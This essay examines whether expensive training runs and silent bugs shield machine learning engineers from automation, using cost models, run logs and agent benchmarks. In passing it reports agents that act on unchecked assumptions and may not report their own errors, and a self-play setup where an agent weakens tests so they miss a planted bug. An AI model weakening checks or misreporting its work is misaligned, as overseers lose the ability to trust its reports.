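# Whether costly failed training runs and silent errors protect machine learning engineering from automation

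## What machine learning engineers do and how training runs go wrong

Machine learning (ML) engineers build, run, debug and maintain the code, data and hardware that train and serve ML models. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training run is one execution of the process that automatically adjusts these parameters, step by step, to fit the model to data. A run can last a few minutes on one chip or several months on many thousands. A mistake in a long run can waste a lot of money, and many mistakes produce no error message.

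The cost of failed runs and the difficulty of noticing errors may keep people in this work after AI systems can write the code, or may favour whichever worker makes the fewest mistakes, human or machine. Some hold that these conditions protect ML engineers from automation, and others that they offer little protection. An intermediate position is that the protection depends on the size of the run.

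### A training job from data to deployment

In November 2026, the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released K2-Horizon, a family of six language models, along with the data, code and training logs. The largest has about 375 billion parameters, and the technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), describes its training in unusual detail. Many ML engineers work on much smaller projects, though the stages of the work are much the same. The running example in *Automating the ML Pipeline*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon University textbook, is a model that estimates house prices for a property website, and training a simple model can take two lines of code.

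Engineers first prepare the data, writing programs that collect documents, remove duplicates, filter out junk and shuffle what remains. For K2-Horizon, the data was web crawls, scientific papers, code and about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text written by other models. Engineers also have to inspect the results. The K2 team built a small tool that displays random documents from any file in the collection, and used it to find many faults in the data programs. Without inspection, such faults can last a long time, because code that transforms data wrongly usually does not crash. Instead, as *Automating the ML Pipeline* points out, the model comes out less accurate.

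The training code comes next. It feeds the model a batch of data, measures the model's error, called the loss, and changes the parameters to reduce it. For a language model, the code takes the probability *p* that the model gave to each correct next token and averages −log *p* over all the tokens. A perfect prediction has a loss of zero. The large K2 model averaged a loss of 0.88 towards the end of its first phase, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 41% for the correct token. Each round of measuring and adjusting is called a step, and this model took 450,000 steps on roughly 34 million tokens each.

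A model of this size does not fit on one chip, so the K2 engineers had to split each layer across the eight chips of a server, spread the parameters over all the servers and keep the pieces in sync. Much of the code for this comes from outside libraries, whose developers change it on their own schedules.

A careful engineer runs small tests before trusting the training code. *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (Karpathy, 2019), a widely read guide by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, lists such tests. An untrained model that sorts images into *n* classes should start with a loss of −log(1/*n*), or about 2.3 for ten classes. The model should be able to memorise two examples perfectly. It should do worse with every input set to zero than with the real data. If any of these tests fails, something is wrong with the code, and the engineer has found out within a few minutes.

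A pilot run is a small training run that tests a choice before a large run depends on it. The K2 team used pilots to choose the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters) and found that the best rate was inversely proportional to the square root of model size, so a model four times larger needs about half the rate. They also halved the batch size in three small models, which lowered training loss by 2.7% to 5.1%.

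Training loss can make a model look better than it is, because the model may have memorised its examples. Engineers therefore keep some data out of training. They measure the validation score on data they can check during the work and the test score on data they hold back until the end, because repeatedly choosing the best version by validation score gradually fits the choice to that data too. In the K2 pilots, the gain from smaller batches shrank to 1.1% and 0.4% on validation data for two of the models, and the third model's loss was 0.1% higher. The team halved the batch size anyway. Pilots can also be misleading about larger runs. For example, the team projected that the data mixture that did best at 1.5 billion parameters would be the worst of three candidates at 32 billion.

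Engineers launch the large run by submitting it to a scheduler, which divides a cluster of chips among jobs, and then have to keep it running. A single broken chip can halt the whole job. *MoFa* (2025) cites the training of Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which had 419 unexpected failures over 54 days on 16,384 chips. To recover from failures, engineers usually save checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters and everything else the run needs to continue, such as the optimiser's internal state and the random seeds. The K2 run saved one about every 250 steps, so a crash lost at most 0.06% of its planned training, plus the time to restart.

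Engineers watch the run while it is going. *K2-V2* (2025), on the family's predecessor, lists the signals to follow: sudden jumps in the loss, the size of the adjustments that each step calls for, and the size of the parameters. For K2-Horizon, a program did the routine part. It read the latest losses every 30 minutes, and if the loss exceeded 0.97 for ten steps in a row and 1.2 on at least one of them, it restarted the run from a checkpoint taken before the trouble began.

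Restarting was not always enough. Near step 199,555 of the first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. After restarts from step 199,500, the loss spiked again at step 199,538 in five of the six attempts that got that far. Going back to step 196,000 got the run past that point, but new spikes appeared later, and the run restarted more than forty times from step 200,500 before a rollback to step 200,000 got it through. The team had deliberately left the program without a guard against such loops. When the run fails repeatedly at one step, an engineer steps in and decides how far to go back. Over both phases, the run went back further than the latest checkpoint 40 times, by as much as 4,217 steps.

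Engineers also evaluate the model during training, because the loss does not show every problem. During a later stage of training for K2-Horizon's 3.7-billion-parameter model, scores on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell by about 28 percentage points and scores on a school mathematics test fell by about 15, with no spike in the loss. Both had recovered by the next checkpoint the team evaluated.

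Once a model passes, engineers convert it to a form that costs little to run and deploy it. They often release it to a small share of users first so that they can withdraw it if it does badly. A model like the house-price one also needs retraining on newer sales as the market changes.

### Loud failures and silent errors

A training run fails when it crashes, diverges (the loss climbs and does not come back down) or produces a model too poor to use. How soon anyone can detect the failure matters most to the dispute over automation.

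A loud failure produces a crash, an error message or an obviously wrong number. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check training software. In one of its cases, a run exhausted the chips' memory at its second step because some documents were very long. With a silent error, the run finishes and reports plausible numbers, but the model is worse or the result is wrong. In another Amazon case, the code left the token that ends a reply out of the loss, so the model wasn't trained when to stop, but the loss still fell as usual.

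The loss could hardly have revealed that, because it measures how well the model fits the tokens it is given, not whether they are the right tokens. Wen and colleagues found 61 problems in the software for training five recent models, and 32 of them were silent. Seven years earlier, Karpathy had written that a misconfigured network raises an error if you are lucky, but mostly "it will train but silently work a bit worse".

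Silent errors also tend to occur outside the model itself. *torchtest2* (2026) examines 28 reported bugs in programs that use PyTorch, a popular library for training models. Thirteen raised an error, six turned out to be questions rather than bugs, and nine were silent. Six of the nine silent bugs were in the code surrounding the model. In one, the program shuffled the inputs and the correct answers separately, so examples no longer matched their labels. A tool that inspects only the model cannot detect this. Detecting a silent error, unlike detecting a crash, also requires a standard of correct output to check against. According to *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026), no universal standard exists, because what counts as correct depends on the operation, the input and the setting.

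### Tasks, occupations and AI progress

A single training job involves data cleaning, distributed computing, experiment design and something like night-shift duty. Official statistics describe this variety poorly. In O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of about 1,000 occupations, the first task listed for computer and information research scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost any computing job.

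Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives a more detailed list for AI research and development alone in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The list has more than sixty tasks under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The "run" tasks include watching training runs and restoring them when they go wrong, keeping large clusters healthy, and keeping models available to users. ML engineering covers most of "build" and "run" and some of the other headings' tasks, such as deciding whether a promising recipe deserves a larger run. People disagree about how soon AI will have the judgement needed for that decision.

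Epoch AI also rates how far current AI automates each task. A rating of 0 means AI adds nothing. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task while a person directs the work and reviews everything. At 4, it completes most of the task from a broad request and a person approves the output, and at 5 it needs little or no human involvement. The ratings are the researchers' own estimates, which they call quite subjective. They also acknowledge that a list based on human workflows could be irrelevant if AI systems do research in some other way.

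People in this dispute often confuse automating tasks with automating an occupation. Automating a task means that a machine does a particular piece of work, which has been happening for years. For example, a program restarted the K2 run after a spike. Automating an occupation means that employers no longer need people for the whole bundle of tasks. The K2 engineers still decided how far to roll back. A company that automated that decision too might employ fewer engineers, or might give the same engineers more runs to look after. In interviews for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), AI researchers judged engineering tasks easier to automate than coming up with ideas, but their view of tasks does not settle how many engineers companies will hire.

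AI progress, meaning how quickly new models improve, is a separate question and the main reason forecasters care about automating AI research. Progress could speed up while every engineer keeps their job, if AI makes each of them much more productive. Epoch AI notes that such gains might start a runaway acceleration well before full automation. Engineers could also lose their jobs without progress speeding up much, if the shortage is of chips rather than labour.

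### Coding agents

Coding agents, the systems that might take over this work, are AI models that can read and edit files, run programs and act on the results over many steps. *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?* (Lynch, 2026) uses "agent" only for the software that connects the model to the computer, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and compares the model to a brain and the agent to a body.

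By late 2026, AI systems do a good deal of real engineering. At Amazon, a coding agent chooses and runs the *Plumbline* checks and traces failures to their causes, while a human reviewer approves its plans and confirms each problem. The newsletter Latent Space, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra heavily before its release, placed it in a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". AI systems have done less well when tested on whole assignments. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports on SWE-CoWork, a benchmark that puts agents in a simulated software company where 26 simulated colleagues hold scattered and sometimes conflicting requirements. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, passed about 63% of the tests of whether their code worked but fully completed fewer than 8% of their assignments. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including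 the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

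## The case that costly runs and silent errors protect the work

An AI agent that often fails can still save an engineer time if its failures are cheap and easy to recognise, because the engineer can discard them and try again. But one large training run may cost millions of dollars, and a bad run may look like a good one. Some people therefore expect companies to hand this work to AI later than most other programming.

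The argument has five premises: trial and error is expensive, feedback is slow, many faults give no signal, much of the skill is unwritten, and someone has to answer for the launch. No one seems to have put all five together. Most of them come from Karpathy, who has since changed his mind about coding agents, and from the eight AI researchers and engineers whom Owen interviewed for Epoch AI in 2024.

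### The premises

AI systems have improved quickly at mathematics and coding, where they can practise. Karpathy's *Verifiability* (2025) gives three conditions for practice to work: the task must be resettable, so that the system can start again; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each attempt. Karpathy does not apply these conditions to training runs, but large runs meet the last two poorly. No company can afford thousands of attempts at a run that occupies thousands of chips for months, and silent errors make the scores unreliable.

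Agents can't learn everything that matters in large runs by practising on small ones. The K2 team's choice of data mixture is one example. One of Owen's interviewees pointed out that humans had already done most of the things AI has done, whereas frontier work includes methods that never worked on small models.

Feedback is slow even on ordinary commercial systems. *MLE Agents* (Raj, 2026) describes agents that improve a large search-ranking system, where each experiment takes hours and offline scores do not always predict the effect on real users. In a training run that lasts months, engineers can track the loss continuously, but the most important scores come late and are hard to trace to the earlier decisions that caused them.

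In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy described a similar problem with reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method for training AI models. The model makes perhaps hundreds of attempts at a problem, and the training reinforces every step of the successful ones, including the wrong turns. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw". Human engineers wait just as long for the results of a training run, so slow feedback favours them only if they learn more from each result. Karpathy thinks people do, because they go back over an attempt and work out which parts went well.

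The third premise, that many faults give no signal, has the best evidence behind it, including the silent problems that Amazon found in training software. *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* also describes faults that are easy to miss. If an engineer mirrors some training images to add variety but forgets to swap the "left" and "right" labels, the model can still work fairly well, because it can learn to recognise mirrored images and reverse its answers for them. An engineer might also mean to limit the size of the adjustments at each step but limit the loss instead, which makes the model ignore the most unusual examples. Karpathy's remedy was to add one complication at a time, predict its effect and investigate any surprise. He thought patience and attention to detail were the qualities most strongly associated with success.

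Three of Owen's interviewees also thought that explicit errors might be easier to debug than bad behaviour without an error message. One described getting mathematically wrong results with no error message. Another asked what a researcher should conclude when an agent tries a method from a paper and reports failure. The method may not work, or the agent may have made a mistake. Such a mistake can do more harm than wasting the run, because the researcher may abandon a good idea.

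The fourth premise is that engineers learn much of this from experience and seldom write it down. One interviewee said a lot of their work was dealing with problems in large computing clusters, which a typical research paper would not mention. Another worked out the undocumented design of a chip to write faster code for it. AI models learn largely from published text, which contains little of this knowledge.

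Karpathy ran into a related difficulty in 2025 while writing nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that cover every step of building a small ChatGPT-style chatbot. His code trained the model on eight chips, which have to combine their adjustments at each step. Karpathy had written his own component for this, but the AI models kept suggesting the PyTorch one that most programmers use. They also added unnecessary safeguards and used outdated functions. He found them "not net useful" there, although they helped with routine code and with a programming language he knew less well. He told Patel that the models were "not very good at code that has never been written before", and that this was one reason he expected slower progress than others did.

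This premise is weaker than it looks, because a model can learn unwritten knowledge once someone records it. Karpathy wrote in 2019 that engineers seldom documented how to train a network well, and then he documented it. The K2 team released its training logs, and a large AI company could train its models on years of private logs.

The last premise concerns responsibility. Karpathy asked in the interview how the law and insurers would treat AI that does office work. He also suspected that driverless taxis rely on more remote staff than passengers realise, which would mean companies have moved the person out of sight rather than removed them. In Raj's system, engineers still choose the objective, direct the search and review the final model. A company may want a named person to approve a multimillion-dollar run even if its agents are very reliable. But one person can approve many runs, so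 this premise protects the role more than the number of jobs.

### When delegation pays

A simple calculation shows how the cost of a run affects the decision to delegate. Suppose a company has to choose who prepares a training run. A human engineer costs *w*ₕ and has a probability *p*ₕ of leaving in an undetected error that ruins the run. An agent costs *w*ₐ and has a probability *p*ₐ of doing the same. A ruined run costs *C*. The expected total is *w*ₕ + *p*ₕ*C* with the human and *w*ₐ + *p*ₐ*C* with the agent, so delegation pays only if

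(*p*ₐ − *p*ₕ) × *C* < *w*ₕ − *w*ₐ

The left side is the expected cost of the agent's extra mistakes, and the right side is the saving on labour. Suppose the agent saves $2,000 of labour (all figures here are illustrative). If the run costs $200, delegating always saves money, because even an agent that ruined every run would waste only $200 per run. If the run costs $100,000, the company can tolerate an extra error risk of up to 2 percentage points. At $5 million, it can tolerate only 0.04 points, or one extra ruined run in 2,500.

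Loud failures matter much less here because checkpoints limit the cost of a crash. The calculation treats a loss of $5 million as 50 times as bad as a loss of $100,000. A laboratory that can afford only one large run would reasonably give the larger loss more weight than that.

Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, made a similar point, though not about training runs. He told Patel that the gap between a demonstration and a product is especially wide where "the cost of failure is too high". His examples were cars and production software, where one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people. He called closing the gap a "march of nines". Getting from 90% reliability to 99% takes about as much work as getting from 99% to 99.9%, and Tesla managed perhaps two or three of these steps while he was there.

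If agents improve in the same way, a high cost delays automation less than one might expect. Each tenfold increase in *C* cuts the tolerable extra risk tenfold, which requires one more nine of reliability. The $5 million run needs about 1.7 more nines than the $100,000 run, or roughly three to four years of work at Tesla's pace. Agents could well improve faster, since Karpathy agreed that software is far easier to change than anything physical.

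### Whether agents make more mistakes

The condition protects engineers only if *p*ₐ is greater than *p*ₕ. If the agent makes fewer ruinous mistakes, the left side is negative, and a more expensive run strengthens the case for using the agent. On a $5 million run, an error rate one percentage point lower is worth $50,000, whether the human or the agent has the lower rate. The cost of the run doesn't determine which of them that is. It has to be measured, and the answer may change with each new generation of models.

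Karpathy's remarks about nanochat are poor evidence about current agents, because his opinion changed within months. In November 2025 he was writing about 80% of his code by hand, and in December agents were writing about 80% of it, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026). He wrote in a February post, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Fortune (2026) reports that in March he left an agent alone for two days to improve the training code of a small language model, and it ran 700 experiments. In May he joined Anthropic's pre-training team, which is responsible for its largest training runs. His job there includes helping to launch a group that uses Claude to speed up pre-training research, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder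 Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026).

He did not withdraw his concern about silent errors. In the January post that The Decoder covers, he wrote that agents had stopped making simple syntax errors but still made "subtle conceptual errors". They acted on wrong assumptions without checking them and did not ask for clarification when confused. He advised anyone whose code matters to "watch them like a hawk". In training code, unchecked wrong assumptions are a likely source of silent errors.

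Owen's interviewees also give the argument less support than some of their remarks suggest. Owen lists monitoring training runs, along with coding and debugging, among the tasks that are easier to automate. He gives monitoring this rating because much of it is repetitive, though he notes that it may need high reliability. He considers it unclear how hard it would be to automate the organisation of training across many machines, partly because the details seldom appear in the text that models learn from. Four interviewees named reliability as an obstacle, but two of them expected reliability to improve substantially within five years.

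### What a reviewer changes

A company can also let an agent write the code and pay a person to check it. If the reviewer costs *w*ᵣ and catches a share *s* of the agent's errors, the arrangement beats an unreviewed human engineer when

((1 − *s*)*p*ₐ − *p*ₕ) × *C* < *w*ₕ − *w*ₐ − *w*ᵣ

The company could have the human engineer's work reviewed too, which matters a great deal on large runs. As another illustration, suppose that the human ruins 1% of runs and the agent 3%, that the agent again saves $2,000, and that a reviewer charges $1,500 and catches 70% of either one's errors. The table compares the expected cost of three arrangements with that of a human engineer working alone.

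| Cost of the run | Agent alone | Agent and reviewer | Human engineer and reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | saves $1,996 | saves about $500 | loses about $1,500 |
| $100,000 | breaks even | saves $600 | loses $800 |
| $5 million | loses $98,000 | saves $5,500 | saves $33,500 |

For training runs that cost less than about $71,000, the cheapest arrangement is an agent working alone. From there to about $333,000, it is cheapest for the agent to write the code and a person to review it. Above that, the agent's extra errors are expensive enough that people keep both jobs. A better reviewer would let the agent write the code for more expensive runs, up to $1 million if the reviewer caught 90% of errors.

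In practice, a reviewer may catch a smaller share of an agent's errors than of a human engineer's. One of Owen's interviewees said that a human engineer can explain parts of their code, while an AI model's explanations are weaker and less closely tied to what the code was meant to do. All four interviewees who discussed reliability said that someone would have to inspect an unreliable AI's work, and that this might use up the time saved. In the example, an agent with a reviewer costs more in labour than a human engineer alone once the review costs more than $2,000.

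Reviewers might also get worse at the job if they stop writing code. Karpathy says his ability to write code by hand is slowly fading, but he regards reviewing as a separate skill. One of Owen's interviewees, however, thought that, at least in new research, a researcher has to write the code and see every decision in it to be able to debug it later. If that is right, human reviewers could catch a smaller share of errors as agents take over more of the coding.

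The reviewer could also be an AI agent. Amazon's agent already does much of the checking of training software, under human supervision. If a second agent could catch as many errors as a human reviewer for a few dollars, companies would have little economic reason to pay people to review the work.

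## The case that they protect little, and the view that run size decides

People who expect little protection from automation mostly agree that large training runs are expensive and that many errors in them produce no warning. But they think this gives companies more reason to automate the search for mistakes, because people often miss them and a machine reads quickly and does not get tired. This argument comes largely from OpenAI and Anthropic, which know their own training runs better than outsiders do but also sell coding agents.

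### Debugging as a search

Much of debugging is searching through existing material: the code, recent changes to it, the logs, and the records of earlier runs that worked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, reports that the model solved 78% of 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments. OpenAI thinks faster debugging could speed up research dramatically, because bugs waste compute and delay the testing of ideas. It therefore sees wasted compute, which makes other people wary of agents, as a reason to want them. Many debugging tasks require a search through a lot of information but no new infrastructure, so OpenAI thinks they "may be an early bellwether for increases in research capability".

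Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes such a search. A routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster with very little explanation. Claude went through the running jobs, testing one setting at a time, until it isolated an obscure debugging flag. It then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. Any experienced engineer would know this method, but Claude finished in about two hours, when Anthropic would normally have expected the work to take two to three days.

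Agents also seem to be picking up some of the knowledge that engineers seldom write down. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help researchers with their experiments. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main help channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the questions. Agents that can read a company's private code can apparently answer many of the questions people used to ask their colleagues. They still need help with longer work. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

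The crashing jobs failed visibly, though, and people go to office hours because they know something is wrong. With a silent error, an agent has no obvious place to start searching and no obvious way to tell when it has finished. Agents' cheap labour partly makes up for this. Few companies would pay an engineer to spend three days looking for a fault that may not exist, but they could have an agent do it before every large run.

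### Practice on planted bugs

An AI system can practise debugging on small training runs, even though it can't practise much on large ones. A trainer plants a bug in a small, working training program and asks the system to fix it. This meets all three of Karpathy's conditions: the trainer can restore the faulty copy after each attempt, a small model trains quickly, and the original program provides a standard for scoring the repair.

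An AI model can even plant the bugs. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), which deals with ordinary software, an agent inserts a bug and weakens the program's tests so that they no longer catch it. An agent then tries to repair the program, and its failed repairs become the starting point for further bugs. In *BuggyMLE* (2026), Wu, Qiang and colleagues applied the idea to ML programs and made more than 6,600 faulty versions of 222 originals.

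Researchers can plant silent errors too. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes SilentTrain Bench, a set of repair tasks in which the fault never raises an error. In one task, a full pass through the training data finishes without processing any data. The agent has to reproduce the fault, repair it and run a command that uses the repaired part. A hidden test then checks the program, so an agent that explains the fault well but doesn't produce a working repair fails.

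It is less clear that the skill carries over to very large runs. Trainers can't plant a fault in a small program if the fault appears only at large scale and its cause is still unknown. The K2 team's recurring loss spikes are a possible example. Repair exercises also always contain a bug, so the agent never has to decide whether to look for one, as an engineer does when a loss curve looks normal. Trainers could address this by mixing in programs without bugs. The first problem is harder, though private logs of past large runs would help.

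### The delegation condition reversed

Delegating a run pays when the agent's extra errors cost less than the labour it saves. Once *p*ₐ falls below *p*ₕ, the agent has no extra errors, and a company might choose it even if it costs more than the engineer. It would do so when

(*p*ₕ − *p*ₐ) × *C* > *w*ₐ − *w*ₕ

Suppose that the engineer ruins 1% of runs and the agent 0.5%, but that the agent costs $10,000 more per run because it repeats its checks many times. (These figures are illustrative, but OpenAI reports that a tenth of its research staff each use more than $7,000 of agent output a day at its public prices.) The two break even on a run that costs $10,000 / 0.005, or $2 million. On a $100,000 run, the agent prevents only $500 of expected losses, so the company keeps the engineer. On a $5 million run, it prevents $25,000 of expected losses, and the company comes out $15,000 ahead. In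 this example, the most expensive runs are the first worth automating.

A company would have trouble telling which case it was in. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing an error rate of 1% from one of 0.5% takes more than 4,000 runs by each worker, and no company trains that many very large models. Managers would have to extrapolate from small runs and planted bugs, or wait until the gap was wide enough to show in a few runs. This uncertainty probably favours engineers for a while, since a company that can't tell the difference may well keep its current arrangement.

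An agent less capable than the engineer can still be worth using as a checker if it catches some of the errors the engineer misses. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change to its code. After testing the reviewer on old changes, the company estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot website, claude.ai, before release. If the same share held for the engineer who ruins 1% of $5 million runs, the checker would prevent an average of about $16,700 in losses per run. The true share for training code could be much lower, because the website bugs were ones that somebody had noticed. The $16,700 figure also leaves out the time people spend on false alarms.

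Such a checker helps the engineer keep the job of writing the code, but it helps the agent more, because the agent makes more errors. The agent in the earlier table that ruins 3% of runs breaks even with the engineer when a run costs $100,000. If both use a checker that catches a third of their errors, the break-even cost rises to $150,000.

### Engineering before ideas

In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes that AI can already automate large parts of AI engineering, perhaps all of it. He thinks the field advances mainly by scaling up a system that works, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which he calls the "schlep of improving and debugging various systems". He is less sure about research, which sometimes needs new ideas. He puts the chance that AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more.

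Most of Clark's evidence comes from benchmarks. In one, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the training code for a small language model. The average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. The result is impressive, but benchmarks like this favour agents by letting them time every change and discard the ones that do not work, an advantage they lack in a months-long run.

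Some people who doubt the more dramatic forecasts also think AI is making the engineering easier. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls the technical problems of scaling up training formidable, but thinks coding assistants are making them approachable and disproving older claims about what building large models involves. He does not expect a runaway acceleration to follow. According to Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, all of Owen's interviewees in 2024 expected the next five years of automation to focus on implementation tasks.

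Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told a machine learning conference in Seoul in July 2026 that researchers should not worry about losing their jobs. He argued that AI lacks the creativity for major breakthroughs, so people will come up with the ideas and AI can run the experiments, as The Information reported. His argument offers little reassurance to engineers whose job is to run the experiments.

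### Small runs first

The intermediate view is that AI will take over small, routine runs well before very large ones. In a June 2026 post, the AI researcher Susan Zhang described the work exposed to automation as tuning configuration files, making small edits to training scripts and waiting for jobs on at most 512 chips.

At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, 512 chips cost about $25,000 a day. Under the assumptions behind the earlier table, an agent working alone is the cheapest choice for runs of up to nearly three days on these chips, and an agent with a human reviewer is the cheapest for longer runs of up to about two weeks. Many ML engineers never train anything larger, so even if this view is right, run size protects rather few people.

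Large runs fail more often than small ones, as well as costing more. Llama 3's training run on 16,384 chips had an unexpected failure about every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a 512-chip job would have one about every four days, so someone who has worked only on small clusters, human or AI, has had little practice with such failures. Wang and Kasikci, two computer scientists at the University of Washington, judge in their slides *Agents need abstractions too* that ML systems have become easier to prototype since 2020 but much harder to put into production. One reason they give is that large-scale behaviour is difficult to simulate and verify.

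AI companies and their staff concede part of this. GPT-6 Astra beat its predecessor at speeding up the training of a small language model on one chip, but OpenAI cautions that the result does not show that it can "design, derisk, and operate frontier scale pretraining runs". Clark expects that the first model to train its own successor will be well short of the best, and thinks that doing the same with the best models may be harder because they cost much more and take the hard work of many people.

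Karpathy thinks agents will work up to large runs by starting with small ones. In a March 2026 post that Fortune quotes, he describes a swarm of agents that tune small models and promote the most promising ideas to "increasingly larger scales", while humans "(optionally) contribute on the edges". His own experiment involved only 630 lines of code. He accepted that the work is much more complex at scale, but called it "just engineering". Human teams already use pilot runs in much the same way. Whether people are optional depends on how often a change that helps a small model harms a large one, and on whether agents or people notice the harm.

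METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, has proposed a measure that resembles a test of the run-size view. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which it and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent does better on smaller budgets and the human on larger ones. METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, starting from a record of about 86 seconds. Interviews with two contributors suggested that each further 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or very roughly $2,500. Across six agent runs, the horizons ranged from $0 to $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress and only picked out lucky timings, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements.

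But METR's budget covers a whole project, including hundreds of dollars or more of experiments, and each training run lasts less than two minutes. The agents fell behind people even though a failed run cost almost nothing, so the cost of failure can't have held them back. METR suggests that agents may find only certain kinds of improvement and then run out of them. That would partly protect engineers on small runs too, at least until models improve. More capable models have come out since July.

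The boundary between small and large runs may soon move. If the agent in the earlier table ruined 1.5% of runs instead of 3%, it would break even at $400,000, and at 1.1% it would break even at $2 million. When the two error rates are equal, the boundary disappears. An agent that improves steadily could therefore be worth using only on small runs for a long time, then quite suddenly become worth using on the largest ones.

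### Five disputed questions

The disagreement comes down to five questions:

1. How much does a failed run cost once checkpoints and cheap tests have limited the damage?
2. How many silent errors can automatic checks and AI agents find?
3. How often do agents introduce errors of their own, and do they report them?
4. How much of the work on real training runs do companies already leave to agents, and on runs of what size?
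5. If agents can do most of the work, does a shortage of compute preserve engineers' jobs or reduce the number that companies need?

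## What a failed run costs and how much cheap tests prevent

A failed run wastes chip time, engineers' time and sometimes months of a product schedule. Only the chip time has a public price. In mid-October 2026, an hour on an H100, the Nvidia chip that many price comparisons use, cost $2.74 in an index of transactions and $3.53 at the median advertised rate, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The hourly price on a one-year contract had risen from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

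*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the price of AI models' output fell during 2026. An agent's labour therefore got cheaper while the chips it might waste got more expensive. The price of chips matters more to a company deciding whether to delegate a large run, because an agent can't save more than the engineer's pay, while the cost of its mistakes rises with the price of chips. In the earlier example, raising the chip price from $2 to $2.74 an hour shortens the longest 512-chip run worth leaving to an unreviewed agent from nearly three days to about two.

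Frontier runs are far larger. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. *The price of the frontier* (Poleg), whose chart runs to July 2026, reports that the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's did in 2023. The highest cost has therefore about doubled each year. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that costs were growing two to three times a year and projected that the largest models would cost over a billion dollars by 2027. Growth since then has been at the low end of that range, although AI companies disclose so little about their newest models that the database could be missing a more expensive run.

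### Chips, price and time to detection

Few faults waste a whole run. If a run uses *N* chips at a price of *P* per chip-hour, and *D* hours pass between the last good checkpoint and the moment someone notices the fault, the loss is

*N* × *P* × *D*

The table applies this to a run on 16,384 chips, the number Meta used for Llama 3.

| Fault | At $2 an hour | At $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Crash one hour after a checkpoint | $33,000 | $45,000 |
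| Error that an evaluation reveals after a day | $790,000 | $1.1 million |
| Silent error found after 14 days | $11 million | $15 million |
| Silent error found at the end of a 54-day run | $42 million | $58 million |

On 200,000 chips at $2 an hour, an hour's delay costs $400,000 and two weeks' delay costs $134 million.

This changes the delegation condition, which treated *C*, the cost of a ruined run, as fixed. If engineers can go back to a good checkpoint, *C* is only *N* × *P* × *D*. Halving the time to detection then halves *C*, so the company can accept twice as much extra error risk from an agent, which makes delegation more attractive even if the agent does not improve.

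The formula can understate the loss. AI laboratories rent much of their capacity on four- or five-year contracts, so they pay for the chips whether or not a run succeeds. A failed run uses up chip time the laboratory could have used to train something else, and that time may be hard to replace. According to SemiAnalysis, by March 2026 customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September, and some were competing to pay $14 an hour for newer Nvidia chips on Amazon's short-notice market. The formula can also overstate the loss, because a silent error may do little damage, or the team may be able to repair the model with extra training.

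### Large runs that went wrong

One of the most detailed public records of a troubled run dates from 2022, when Meta published the logbook its engineers kept while training OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, on 992 chips. The accompanying paper, *OPT: Open Pre-trained Transformer Language Models* (2022), reports at least 35 manual restarts because of hardware failures over two months and estimates more than 70 automatic ones. The team removed more than 100 servers from the job. When the loss diverged, the engineers lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. They also tried a simpler optimiser partway through, but switched back when progress stalled.

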